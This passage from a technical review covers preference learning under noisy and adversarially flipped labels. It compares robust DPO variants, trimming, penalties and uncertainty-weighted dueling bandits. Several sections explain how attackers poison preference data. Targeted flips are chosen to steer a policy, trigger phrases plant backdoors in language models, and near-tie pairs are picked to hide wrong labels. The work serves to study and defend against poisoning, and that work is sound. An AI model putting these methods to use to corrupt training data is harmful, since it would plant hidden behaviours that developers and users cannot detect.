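Menon and colleagues tested ordinary clipping and the partially Huberised loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 40% of training labels corrupted, accuracy was 61.4% with the standard loss, 56.7% with ordinary clipping and 83.6% with the partially Huberised loss. Without added noise, the figures were 92.4%, 88.3% and 91.6%. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller gain from the partially Huberised loss with a different network. With half the labels corrupted, accuracy was 74.1% with that loss and 70.9% with the standard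 loss. Limiting the length of the model's vector of raw scores instead gave 84.4%.

The best cap may also change during training. Ye and colleagues reset it at every step, after estimating which labels are wrong by fitting two overlapping groups to the losses. This raised average accuracy across five kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 from 60.4% with a fixed cap to 74.0%. The losses on a set of near-tie queries would not form two groups, because correct and wrong labels have about the same loss.

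Winsorising is related to trimming, but it replaces extreme values with a cap instead of deleting them. *CompassDPO* (2026), a method for safety training that first appeared as winsorised DPO, uses the margin to control how unreliable comparisons affect each batch. In general, the effect of winsorising depends on which quantity the developer caps. If the developer caps the label's weight, an implausible label still influences training, but only with the capped weight. If the developer caps the loss or the margin, the gradient beyond the cap is zero, so the label has no more effect than a trimmed one.

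### Clipping with added noise

Menon and colleagues note that clipping is also used in privacy research because it stops any single example from dominating an update. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record barely changes the probability of any training outcome. A common way to achieve this is to clip each example's gradient, sum the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to the clipping threshold.

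A simplified example shows why adding noise can limit leverage when clipping alone can't. Suppose training adds one random vector to the summed gradient, with a standard deviation of 5 in each direction. In the original two-direction example, where every pair has length 1, a flip changes the sum by 1 and moves the fit by 0.004 along A or 0.4 along B. The noise moves the fit by about 0.02 along A and 2 along B. Low curvature magnifies both effects equally, so the flip's effect is a fifth as large as the noise's in both directions. Someone guessing from the fitted parameters alone which of the two labels the dataset contained would be right about 54% of the time.

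Almost all of the lost accuracy is along direction B. Chance variation in the labels gives the fitted parameter a standard deviation of about 0.06 along A and 0.63 along B. The added noise is small compared with the variation along A, but about three times the variation along B. This is hard to avoid, because a guarantee that no single label can change the model much also limits what the model can learn from each label, while a coverage rule chooses queries because one answer should change the model a lot. Shrinking the dataset increases the loss, since the curvature falls while the noise needed for the same protection stays the same.

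The protection also weakens with more flips. If ten flips all push in the same direction along A, their combined effect is twice the standard deviation of the noise, and the guess is right about 84% of the time.

In an active run, each label is used to retrain the model after every round of queries. If a label is in the data for 25 rounds, the noise in each round must be five times as large as for a single round to give the same overall protection. But the guarantee also covers the choice of later queries, as long as the selection rule uses only the noisy models. Trimming and ordinary clipping don't provide this guarantee for later queries.

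## Do these losses hold when an adversary chooses the flips?

These losses mostly don't hold when an adversary chooses the flips. In one comparison, rDPO cut DPO's distance from the cleanly trained policy to about a quarter when the flips were random, but nearly quadrupled it when an attacker aimed them at a target. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to surprising labels, did about as badly under attack. A penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model helped more, but it also limits what the policy learns from correct labels.

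### Why chosen errors add up

The logistic loss on one comparison splits into two parts:

−log σ(z) = log[2 cosh(z/2)] − z/2.

The first part is the same for either label. In a log-linear model, the labels therefore affect training only through the sum of the feature differences, S = Σv. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one v in this sum. Robust DPO multiplies the −z/2 term by 1/(1 − 2ε), which has the same effect as multiplying S by that factor.

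Random flips at rate ε shrink S to (1 − 2ε)S on average, so rDPO's factor restores it. If an adversary chooses which pairs to flip, S loses twice the sum of v over those pairs. The factor then restores S only if those pairs contribute a share ε of the original sum. If they contribute more than half, S reverses direction and the factor makes the reversed sum larger.

Suppose 100 comparisons in one direction split 60–40. Twenty random flips leave an average split of 56–44, from which rDPO with ε = 0.2 recovers the original probability of 0.60. An adversary would instead flip 20 majority labels, leaving a 40–60 split. DPO then fits 0.40, cDPO fits 0.44 and rDPO fits 0.33, so rDPO's correction gives a worse estimate than DPO, which has no correction.

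The gap between random and chosen flips widens as the dataset grows. With 160,000 pairs, each with a vector v of length 1, and a 30% flip rate, the sum of v over randomly flipped pairs is typically 183 away from its average. If an attacker could find 48,000 pairs whose vectors all pointed the same way, their sum would have length 48,000. Real pairs point in many directions, so an actual attack falls well short of that.

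Losses that discount surprising labels fail more abruptly than DPO. Without a penalty, the sigmoid loss takes a majority vote in each direction. If 100 labels are split 60–40, nine chosen flips leave its result unchanged and eleven reverse it completely, while eleven flips move DPO's fitted probability only from 0.60 to 0.49. Reversing a 90–10 split takes 41 flips, so an attacker would do better to target narrow majorities, which near-tie queries tend to produce.

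A flip budget stated as a share of the whole dataset can also be misleading. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses labels on a single topic so the reward model scores that topic wrongly. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons concern the topic and split 80–20, an attacker needs to flip 31 labels, or 0.31% of the dataset, to reverse the majority. With ε set to 0.0031, rDPO and cDPO are almost identical to DPO.

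### What a targeted attack has to achieve

A targeted attacker wants training to end at a particular policy, with parameters θ†. In their work on attacks, Yang and colleagues express this goal as a condition on the gradient. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at θ†. If the flips' contributions to the gradient at θ† add up to −g†, the total gradient there is zero, so training on the altered labels will settle at θ†. In the 60–40 example, suppose the attacker wants a fitted probability of 0.40. The clean gradient there has length 20 and each flip contributes 1, so the attacker needs 20 flips.

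To plan such an attack, the attacker has to know the comparisons and their labels, the features, the reference model, β and any penalty. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, but the attacker can use an approximate solution. If the flips leave a gradient of length r at the target θ†, training ends within r/m of θ†, where m is the lowest curvature.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the attack needs at least

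(‖g†‖ − r)/(2β)

flips, because no flip can change the gradient by more than 2β when feature vectors have length at most 1. In the example this gives a minimum of 10. The true number is twice that because the pairs have length 1 instead of the maximum of 2.

Most of the protection that a low β seems to offer cancels out. A low β weakens each flip's push in the formula, but g†, apart from any penalty, is also proportional to β. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that a lower β made language models easier to poison, because it let them move further from the reference.

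A second result gives conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach the target. Let B be the largest push from any flip, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar pairs align, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same or opposite directions. The attack is impossible if

(‖g†‖ − r)² > B²[K + μK(K − 1)].

With B = 1, the formula limits the combined push of 100 flips to 10 if μ is 0, about 46 if μ is 0.2, and 100 if μ is 1. So spreading queries over different directions could make it harder for an attacker to combine flips. But μ depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so one near-duplicate can make this guarantee useless.

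An attacker needs fewer flips when the dataset is smaller. Without a penalty, g† is a sum over comparisons, so if the mix of pairs stays the same, cutting 20,000 labels to 2,000 cuts the number of flips needed by a factor of ten. The percentage of labels the attacker must flip stays the same.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using a target they had built to be reachable with seven flips. Retraining on the attacked labels moved the policy about 0.224 from the clean policy and left it 0.012 from the target. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an attacker who adds new comparisons. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of additions needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

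### A comparison on 160,000 pairs

In their work on defences, Yang and colleagues compared robust versions of DPO on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs, using 384 features from a frozen text-embedding model. They flipped 48,000 labels (30%), chosen in one of three ways: at random, by longest v (the highest-impact attack), or to push the policy toward a target as far from the reference as the clean solution but in the opposite direction.

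The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each final policy and the one that DPO learned on clean labels, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. In the attacked runs, rDPO used the true flip rate and the trimming methods used the true number of flips. Both settings were zero in the clean runs.

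| Method | No flips | Random | Highest-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
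| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Robust DPO (rDPO) performs best under random flips but worst under targeted ones. At ε = 0.3 it multiplies S by 2.5, which corrects the average effect of random flips but also amplifies any reversal caused by targeted ones. In parameter space, the attacker's target was about 40 from the clean solution, with the reference halfway between them. Plain DPO ended about 31 from the clean solution, while rDPO and Dr. DPO ended 54 to 58 away, further than the target.

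The highest-impact attack had no target, but it still moved the DPO solution about 25 away from the clean solution, which is farther than the reference is from the clean solution. This suggests that the longest pairs accounted for more than half of S in some directions, which would explain why rDPO also made that attack worse.

Dr. DPO favours labels to which the model already assigns high probability. Yang and colleagues note that these can be the attacked labels once the model has begun to fit them, while correct labels that contradict them look like outliers. They ran Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, where it has the same best fit as the sigmoid loss, so their experiment also tests a redescending loss against chosen flips. Their results call for caution because Dr. DPO ended almost exactly where DPO did on clean labels, although the two losses generally have different best fits.

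Trim-K did best against the highest-impact attack because it removed exactly the 48,000 flipped pairs. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from losing those pairs, and trimming clean data by the same amount also gives 0.018. Under random flips, only about 30% of the pairs Trim-K removed had wrong labels, so it did little better than DPO.

Against the targeted attack, Trim-K was worse than no defence. It removed 20,232 flipped pairs but also 27,768 correct ones, including many of the long pairs that counteracted the attack. Among pairs with non-zero impact, trimming lowered the share of flipped labels only from 38% to 36%.

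The penalty, with λ = 0.001 on the average loss, helped much more against targeted flips. It reduced DPO's distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. This λ is large for this setting because, with 384 features and no v longer than 2, the curvature of the average loss, averaged over directions, can't exceed about 0.0026.

Most of that small gain from trimming came from the choice of which pairs to remove. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of pairs at random from those with non-zero impact, the distance under the targeted attack was 0.009 higher than with Trim-K. On clean or randomly flipped labels, random removal did slightly better than removing the longest pairs.

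Wasserstein DPO had the smallest distance under the targeted attack, but it seems to have learned little from any of the labels. Its four distances are nearly equal, and a policy that never left the reference would have the same distance in every column. The method was designed for differences between the training data and the population where the model will be used. This implementation penalises movement away from the reference. Near ties, the penalty is roughly equivalent to λ = 0.01, ten times as strong as in the other methods.

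KLDPO, which also targets such differences, gives more weight to surprising labels, the reverse of Dr. DPO. A label whose loss is 0.1 above the batch average gets about seven times the weight of an average one. As the model starts to fit the majority, the labels that contradict the majority therefore gain influence on training. This kept the distance at about 0.1 under every kind of flip, but the distance was also 0.089 with no flips.

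Defenses against adversarial flips can move the policy even when there is no attack. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the policy 0.069 from the clean DPO solution, more than the 0.041 that 30% random flips moved plain DPO. Trim-K with K wrongly set to 48,000 moved the policy 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K moved it 0.007.

These figures measure distance from a policy and don't directly measure the quality of its responses. The random column averages ten runs, but each chosen-flip column comes from a single fixed attack. The targeted flips were designed to mislead plain DPO, so an attacker who designed flips against a particular defence might do more damage. Yang and colleagues used a fixed dataset with no active selection. They describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are.

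### Smaller attacks and wrong budgets

At lower flip rates, the penalty can do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets, with budgets from 5% to 30%. The next table gives distances averaged over three runs. These distances compare only the preferred and rejected responses to each held-out prompt, so they aren't comparable with the figures above.

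| Dataset | Flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| | 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| | 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Helpful-harmless | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| | 20% | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.104 | 0.066 |
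| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| | 10% | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| | 20% | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty at least doubled the distance on every dataset. It helped on all three datasets only when at least 20% of labels were flipped. Trimming without a penalty never clearly beat DPO.

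The 5% results may understate what a small attack can do. The attacker aimed at the same distant target at every budget, and the 5% attack achieved only about a third of the required gradient shift. An attacker with few flips could choose a nearer target or a single topic. The sweep didn't include rDPO or Dr. DPO. With ε = 0.05, rDPO would multiply S by only 1.11, so its amplification should be much milder than at 30%.

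The trimming guarantees fail if K is too low, but in practice a wrong K hardly affected the penalised methods. Yang and colleagues fixed the attack at 20% and varied the assumed budget from 0% to 32%. As the assumed budget rose, the distance for Trim-K on the Stanford data fell slightly with a penalty, from 0.039 to 0.036, but rose without one, from 0.074 to 0.089.

They also chose K by comparing each candidate with the clean policy on held-out prompts, which a real defender couldn't do. For Trim-K without a penalty, K = 0 (no trimming) was best in eight of nine runs. With a penalty, the best K was usually the largest candidate. The K that brings the policy closest to the clean one is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels an attacker has flipped.

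A small neural network trained on the same kind of features showed a similar pattern. With 30% targeted flips, the distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with a penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with a penalty. The effect of a flip changes as a neural network trains, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the trimming scores every 500 steps. This lowered the distance for Trim-K with a penalty to 0.106.

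### Poisoned labels in language models

Language-model studies usually test a different attack, in which a trigger phrase accompanies the flipped labels. In one attack in *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the attacker reverses the labels on some comparisons and adds a fixed phrase to their prompts, aiming to make the model behave badly only when the phrase appears. Fu and colleagues measured success by how far the phrase lowered a reward model's score compared with a cleanly trained model.

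With Llama-2-7B and the helpful-harmless dataset, the average drop was 30.0 points for DPO, 28.6 for rDPO and 22.7 for IPO, the variant with a squared loss. The small difference between DPO and rDPO is unsurprising, because the rDPO correction can't remove errors that all point the same way, and at a low ε it amplifies them only slightly.

IPO performed best even though its loss does not limit the influence of an implausible label. Fu and colleagues suggest that it overfits less. In this attack, every comparison that contains the trigger has a reversed label, so there are no correct labels to offset the flipped ones. The flipped labels soon stop being implausible under the model, so a loss that discounts implausible labels has little effect. IPO does have a finite target for the margin, which limits how strongly the model learns even a unanimous set of labels. However, IPO was worse at confining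 the damage to prompts with the trigger. On prompts without it, helpfulness scores differed from the clean model's by 21 points under IPO and by 12 under DPO.

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by choosing the flips. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness and used a cleanly trained model to choose influential pairs to poison. With a trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the data this way (about 212 comparisons) raised Llama 2's harmfulness to 3.42 on a five-point scale after five passes over the data. Poisoning random pairs gave 2.26 at 0.5% of the data and 3.43 at 4%.

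A labeller who can't edit prompts can't add a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that, without a trigger, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, and they consider even 25% impractical for a real attacker. Their goal was to make the model harmful in general, which probably takes more flips than changing its behaviour on one topic.

The attacker also needs a model similar to the one being trained. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. A run with active query selection would be even harder to attack because the model changes between rounds.

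Trimming by loss did little to stop the triggered attack. When Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss, they missed most of the poisoned ones, whether these had been selected deliberately or at random. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss would have caught about 60% of the deliberately selected ones, because the model had fit those flipped labels especially well.

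Attackers may also prefer near ties because wrong labels are harder to spot there. In tests on UltraFeedback, Fu and colleagues poisoned pairs whose outputs were about equal in overall quality but differed in the attribute under attack, such as honesty. A rule that queries near ties in overall quality would send many such pairs to the labeller, and a second labeller asked only which output is better overall might see nothing wrong with the flipped label.

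## Can weighting labels by uncertainty offset active selection?

Weighting labels by uncertainty can offset part of the extra influence they gain from active selection, but it requires more labels. The method gives a label less weight when earlier comparisons provide little information about its pair, so the weight depends on leverage, which a margin-based loss doesn't take into account. Its guarantees hold even when the learner picks the queries and an adversary picks which labels to flip. Much of that protection comes from the learner allowing for more error and asking more questions. For a model trained once on a finished dataset, the weights reduce a flipped label's effect only modestly.

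### Position instead of surprise

Robust regression can weight a point based on its residual (the gap between the recorded outcome and the prediction) or on its position relative to the other points. Redescending losses use the residual. Statisticians call weights that depend only on position Mallows-type weights, after Colin Mallows.

In logistic regression the residual always lies between −1 and 1, whereas in ordinary linear regression it can be any size and a robust method has to limit it. A label's contribution to the gradient in logistic regression is the residual times v, so it can grow without limit only if v does.

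Suppose 100 labels on pairs of length 1 in one direction split 88–12, which gives a fitted parameter of about 2. Adding one wrong label on a pair of length 1,000 in the same direction lowers the parameter to about 0. A label's push on the fit is its residual, which is at most 1, times the pair's length, so the wrong label can push by up to 1,000, while the other labels together can't push by more than 100. With a position weight of 1/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the pair's length, the wrong label can push no harder than any other, and the parameter stays at about 1.9.

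A redescending loss would also give this label almost no weight once the model had learned from the others, because the label's margin would be about −2,000. But the loss wouldn't downweight a long pair at right angles to θ, because that pair's margin is zero whatever its length. Limiting a label's influence for every possible pair therefore requires a weight based on the pair's position.

Position weights also keep the true parameters as the target of the fit. At those parameters, the residual of an honest label averages zero for every pair, even after multiplication by a weight that doesn't depend on the label. Residual weights generally lack this property, which is why the sigmoid loss fits a 60% preference as a certainty.

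Preference models often use features of limited length, so position matters mostly through direction, which Trim-K's length-based score ignores.

### A learner that picks its own comparisons

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) built position weights into a method that chooses queries. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and gets feedback only on its choices. In a dueling bandit, it chooses two options each time and learns which one won.

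In each of T rounds, the learner sees a context x, such as a prompt, and picks two outputs. The true score of an output is θ*ᵀφ, where φ is a list of d known features with length at most 1, and θ* has length at most B. The first output wins with probability σ(θ*ᵀv), where v here is the first output's features minus the second's. The adversary then sees the pair and the true label and can flip the label, up to C times over all T rounds. In earlier work on label flips in dueling bandits, the adversary acted before the learner picked its pair, which makes the attack weaker.

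At the start of round t, the learner fits θ by solving

λθ + Σ wᵢ[σ(vᵢᵀθ) − oᵢ]vᵢ = 0,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds i. The recorded label oᵢ is 1 if the first output won and 0 otherwise, λ is the strength of a penalty pulling θ towards zero, and wᵢ is the weight. With every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary logistic regression with a penalty.

To set the weights, the learner keeps a running information matrix,

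Mₜ = λI + κ Σ wᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and κ is the smallest slope that σ can have at any margin the model allows. Since the true slope is never below κ, Mₜ is a floor under the curvature of the weighted loss. The uncertainty of a new pair is uₜ = √(vₜᵀMₜ⁻¹vₜ), which is large if earlier pairs barely cover its direction. The weight is

wₜ = min{1, α/uₜ},

where α is a threshold fixed in advance. Pairs with uncertainty below α get full weight, and any other pair gets just enough weight to make wₜuₜ equal to α.

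Di and colleagues motivate this choice with an approximate calculation in which uₜ² bounds the variance of the model's predicted probability for the pair. The learner never revises a weight, so an early label keeps its low weight even after many later pairs have covered the same direction.

The selection rule picks the pair with the largest value of (φ_a + φ_b)ᵀθₜ + ρuₜ, where φ_a and φ_b are the features of the two outputs and ρ is a constant defined below. The first term favours outputs with high estimated scores, and the second favours pairs the learner is unsure about.

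### Why C flips add a fixed amount of error

A flip changes oᵢ by 1, so it changes the left side of the fitting equation by wᵢvᵢ. The proof measures this change as wᵢ√(vᵢᵀMₜ⁻¹vᵢ), which gives more weight to poorly covered directions. When the learner set the weight, this quantity was wᵢuᵢ, which is at most α. The matrix M only grows as labels arrive, so the quantity can't rise above α later. Therefore C flips add at most αC, whichever labels the adversary picks.

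Adding the two ordinary sources of error gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round,

√[(θₜ − θ*)ᵀMₜ(θₜ − θ*)] ≤ ρ, where ρ = √λ·B + αC + √(d·log[(1 + 2T/λ)/δ]/κ).

The first part of ρ is the bias from the penalty, the second is the error from flipped labels, and the third is chance variation in the unflipped labels. The confidence set contains the parameter settings within ρ of the fit. Choosing α = √d/(C√κ) makes αC equal to √(d/κ), which is of no higher order than the third part, so ρ no longer grows with C.

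This guarantee covers active selection, unlike those for rDPO and Trim-K. The bound holds even when the adversary's flips change which pairs the learner queries next.

### What the flips cost over a run

Regret measures how far the learner's choices fall short. In each round it is twice the score of the best available output minus the scores of the two outputs the learner picked. Di and colleagues prove that with λ = 1/B² the total over T rounds is at most of order

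d√T/κ + dC/κ,

ignoring logarithms. The proof shows that the regret in a round is at most 2ρuₜ and then splits the rounds by weight. Rounds with full weight contribute the d√T/κ term, as they would without an adversary. In the down-weighted rounds, the total cost is at most of order dρ/(ακ). A small α therefore keeps ρ low but makes these rounds more expensive, and the chosen α balances the two effects to give dC/κ.

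No algorithm can do better in general. Di and colleagues construct d possible worlds, in each of which one of d outputs is best and the others tie. The adversary replaces the results of the first C comparisons that include the best output with coin tosses. After Cd/4 rounds, at least half of the outputs have appeared in fewer than C comparisons. If the best output is among them, the learner has no information about it and has already lost an amount of order dC. The factor 1/κ comes from stretching the scores without changing the choice probabilities, so each mistake causes a larger loss.

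This worst case uses a link function with a constant slope. The logistic function's slope varies, and κ is the slope at the largest possible margin, 2B. For B = 2, κ is about 1/57, compared with a slope of 1/4 at a tie. A second version of the algorithm estimates the slope for each pair, which removes κ from the term that grows with √T. The corruption term becomes dBC/κ. It still depends on κ because the adversary can reserve its flips for pairs with large margins, where the curvature that limits the effect of a wrong label is lowest.

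### Choosing the threshold without knowing C

The formula for α depends on C, which a developer rarely knows. Di and colleagues replace C with a tolerance C̄ chosen in advance. If the true number of flips is at most C̄, the regret is of order d√T/κ + dC̄/κ. If there are more flips, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret grows no faster than T.

Setting C̄ to about √T doesn't change the order of the bound, because the two terms are then equal. That allows 100 flips in 10,000 rounds, or 1% of labels, but only 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. According to a 2022 result by He, Zhou, Zhang and Gu, which Di and colleagues cite, no algorithm with near-optimal regret when there are no flips can keep its regret growing more slowly than T once an adversary of this kind makes on the order of √T flips.

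Random noise at a steady rate uses up such a budget. If 5% of labels are wrong by accident, C is 0.05T and the bound grows in proportion to T, so it no longer guarantees that the learner improves. Honest disagreement about near ties doesn't count toward C, since σ already accounts for it.

### Tests on simulated attacks

Di and colleagues tested the method with d = 5, 32 possible outputs, 2,000 rounds and C = 45, and averaged ten runs. They used four attacks:

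- flipping the first 45 labels
- flipping labels at random until the budget ran out
- flipping only labels that agreed with the true preference
- making one inferior output win every comparison it appeared in, until the budget ran out

Under the first two attacks, the weighted method had lower regret than three existing algorithms, one of which uses the same symmetric selection rule without the weights. The researchers report that the weighted method also performed well under the other two attacks. They tuned the others separately for each attack but set the weighted method's threshold from C alone. In a second test, they flipped between 20 and 200 labels at the start of the run. Regret rose roughly in line with the number of flips and was clearly lowest for the weighted method.

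Attacks at the start of a run favor this method because it gives early labels the lowest weights. With the theorem's settings for this experiment, the first label on a pair of maximum length would have a weight of only about 0.09. Attacks that began after the weights had risen would be a harder test.

The theorem gives no useful bound at this scale. With these values, the explicit bound on the full-weight rounds alone is more than 600,000, whereas the total regret can't exceed 16,000. The theorem describes how regret grows over very long runs, and the evidence that the method works in short ones comes from the simulations.

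### What the weights do to one fit

Giving every label in a direction the same weight w < 1 has the same effect as strengthening the penalty from λ to λ/w. For ten labels split 5–5 with λ = 1, flipping one label shifts the fitted parameter by 0.29 when the weights are 1 and by 0.15 when they are 0.25. Lower weights also reduce the influence of correct labels. If all ten labels agree, the same change in weights lowers the fitted parameter from 1.63 to 0.78.

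The actual weights are unequal because they rise as a direction gets more labels. The table applies them to the earlier dataset of near ties, with 1,000 labels in direction A and ten in direction B. It uses λ = 1, κ = 0.1 and C = 10, which give α = 0.45.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, from first label to last | 0.45 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.54 |
| Shift from one flip, without weights | 0.004 | 0.29 |
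| Shift from one flip, with weights | 0.002 to 0.004 | 0.20 to 0.24 |

Labels in A reach full weight after fewer than 60 comparisons, while all ten labels in B stay at about half weight. Flipping a label in B still moves the fit about fifty to sixty times as far as a typical flip in A, compared with about seventy times without weights. Down-weighting the B labels also removes much of the curvature that constrains the B parameter.

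Weighting helps most when labels with different weights affect the same parameter. In A, the first label has less than half the influence of the last, so a few early mistakes matter less once the learner has covered that direction well. A developer who stops after ten labels in B gets little of this benefit.

The argument behind the αC term gives a strict limit for a single fit. If the pairs stay the same and the slope stays above κ, flipping one label moves the parameters by at most α, with distance measured by M. Uncertainty weighting therefore puts the same cap on every label in this measure, but the cap allows a larger change in a sparse direction than in a dense one. In the example, the limit is 0.37 along B and 0.045 along A.

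### Protection through further queries

The rest of the protection comes from further queries in uncertain directions. A down-weighted label adds less to M, so its direction still looks uncertain and the ρuₜ term in the selection rule keeps favouring pairs there. If an early label was wrong, later ones can outweigh it. The regret bound relies on this, because every high-regret choice in an uncertain direction also yields a label that reduces the uncertainty there.

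Weighting labels by uncertainty works against the reason for active selection. Without weights, a new pair adds information in proportion to κu², which is why coverage rules favor pairs with large u. With weights, a pair above the threshold adds only καu. A coverage rule would still rank those pairs in the same order, but each one adds less information. In direction B, doubling the information takes 10 labels without weights and 19 with them.

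The confidence set is also far wider than the shifts in the table. In the same example, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, ρ is about 20, so the guarantee allows an error of about 16 along direction B and 2 along direction A. Since no true parameter can be larger than 1, the example is too small for the guarantee to rule anything out in either direction.

Getting one good model at the end is also a different goal from keeping regret low. Regret depends on the quality of every output the learner picks along the way, so the selection rule favours outputs expected to be good, even if a pair of poor ones would be more informative. Dividing the regret bound by T bounds the average shortfall per round, which is also the expected shortfall of a choice rule taken from a randomly picked round. The corruption part of this bound is (d/κ)(C/T), which comes to 10 with 100 parameters, κ = 0.1 and 1% of labels flipped,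 ignoring constants and logarithms. For B = 1, regret in a single round can't exceed 4, so the bound is again uninformative.

All of these results assume that scores are linear in known features. Di and colleagues leave robust methods for neural networks to future work. When a network learns its own features, each pair's position in feature space changes during training, so a weight set at query time can become outdated. Recomputing the weights at the end would fix this, but the proof would no longer hold because the new weights would depend on labels collected since the query.

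### Fixing the weight before the label exists

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends the method to an agent that has to avoid rare bad outcomes. The agent maximises its average return over only the worst share q of runs, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. In each episode it carries out a plan, and a labeller compares the result with a fixed reference run. Each episode gives only one label, so the agent can't check an answer by repeating the question.

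The agent observes its own run and computes the weight before the labeller produces the true label, which the adversary may then flip. Neither the label nor the flip can therefore affect the weight, so the errors in honest labels still average zero after weighting.

Over T episodes with known dynamics, the regret is at most of order (d/κ)√(T/q) + dC/(κq). Focusing on bad outcomes with q = 0.2 multiplies the ordinary term by about 2.2 and the corruption term by 5. Ni and Lai explain that this risk measure can weight a single bad run up to 1/q times as heavily as an average would, so errors concentrated on bad runs do more damage.

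The method was tested on a small problem with nine possible plans and four outcomes. With q = 0.2, 6,000 episodes and 20 flips, its mean regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four attacks. A comparison method, which gave every label full weight and widened its confidence set to allow for 20 flips, had a mean regret between 5,367 and 5,505. When the agent also had to learn how its actions led to outcomes, mean regret was between 3,558 and 3,630 for the first method and between 5,943 and 6,026 for the comparison method.

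The weights therefore cut regret by about half with known dynamics, but probably not mainly by improving the fit. The comparison method has to allow for flips at full weight, so its confidence set is much wider and it explores more. A third method, with full weights and no allowance for flips, sometimes had lower regret than either, but its confidence set became unreliable. With known dynamics and 80 flips, that set failed to contain the true parameters throughout the run in every trial, whereas the other two methods' sets always contained them. In this experiment, weighting helped mainly by keeping the confidence set valid without making it very wide.

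### A budget for the size of the errors

An older approach sets a limit on the total error in the answers instead of using weights. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) wanted to recommend a policy to a decision-maker after asking them roughly ten questions. Their main application is deciding how a Los Angeles agency should allocate scarce housing to homeless people.

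The method keeps a set of all the preference weights that a user might have. If users made no mistakes, each answer would remove the weights that contradict it. To allow for mistakes, when a user says they prefer output 1 to output 2, the method only requires output 1's utility to be greater than output 2's minus an error eₖ. The errors across all questions must total at most a budget Γ. The method then looks for questions that lead to the best guaranteed recommendation, even with the least helpful answers possible.

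Because Γ limits the total size of the errors rather than their number, it mainly tolerates wrong answers on near ties. With Γ = 0.5, the user could choose the worse option five times if the true gap was 0.1 each time. But a single wrong answer at a gap of 0.6 would remove the user's true preferences from the set and the guarantee would fail, so an adversary needs to flip only one such answer. Vayanos and colleagues contrast their budget with an earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that limits the number of wrong answers. They consider that method too conservative because it allows mistakes that an honest user is unlikely to make, but a developer guarding against deliberate flips would want to allow for those mistakes.

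Vayanos and colleagues prove that no question improves the worst-case utility if the possible recommendations form a convex set, as when the system can blend options freely.

Asking questions helped considerably when the list of options was fixed. On simulated users, the researchers scaled guaranteed utility so that 0 means asking nothing and 1 means knowing the user's preferences exactly. For the worst-off user, their method scored 0.62 after one question, 0.87 after five and 0.91 after ten. After ten questions, random selection scored 0.54, Bertsimas and O'Hair's method 0.40, and three others between 0.25 and 0.50. The advantage was much smaller on a measure the method doesn't optimise. After ten questions, its recommendation ranked 4.3 on average in the user's true order of preference, while the best rival's ranked 4.0.

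## What have experiments with selected queries and noisy labels found?

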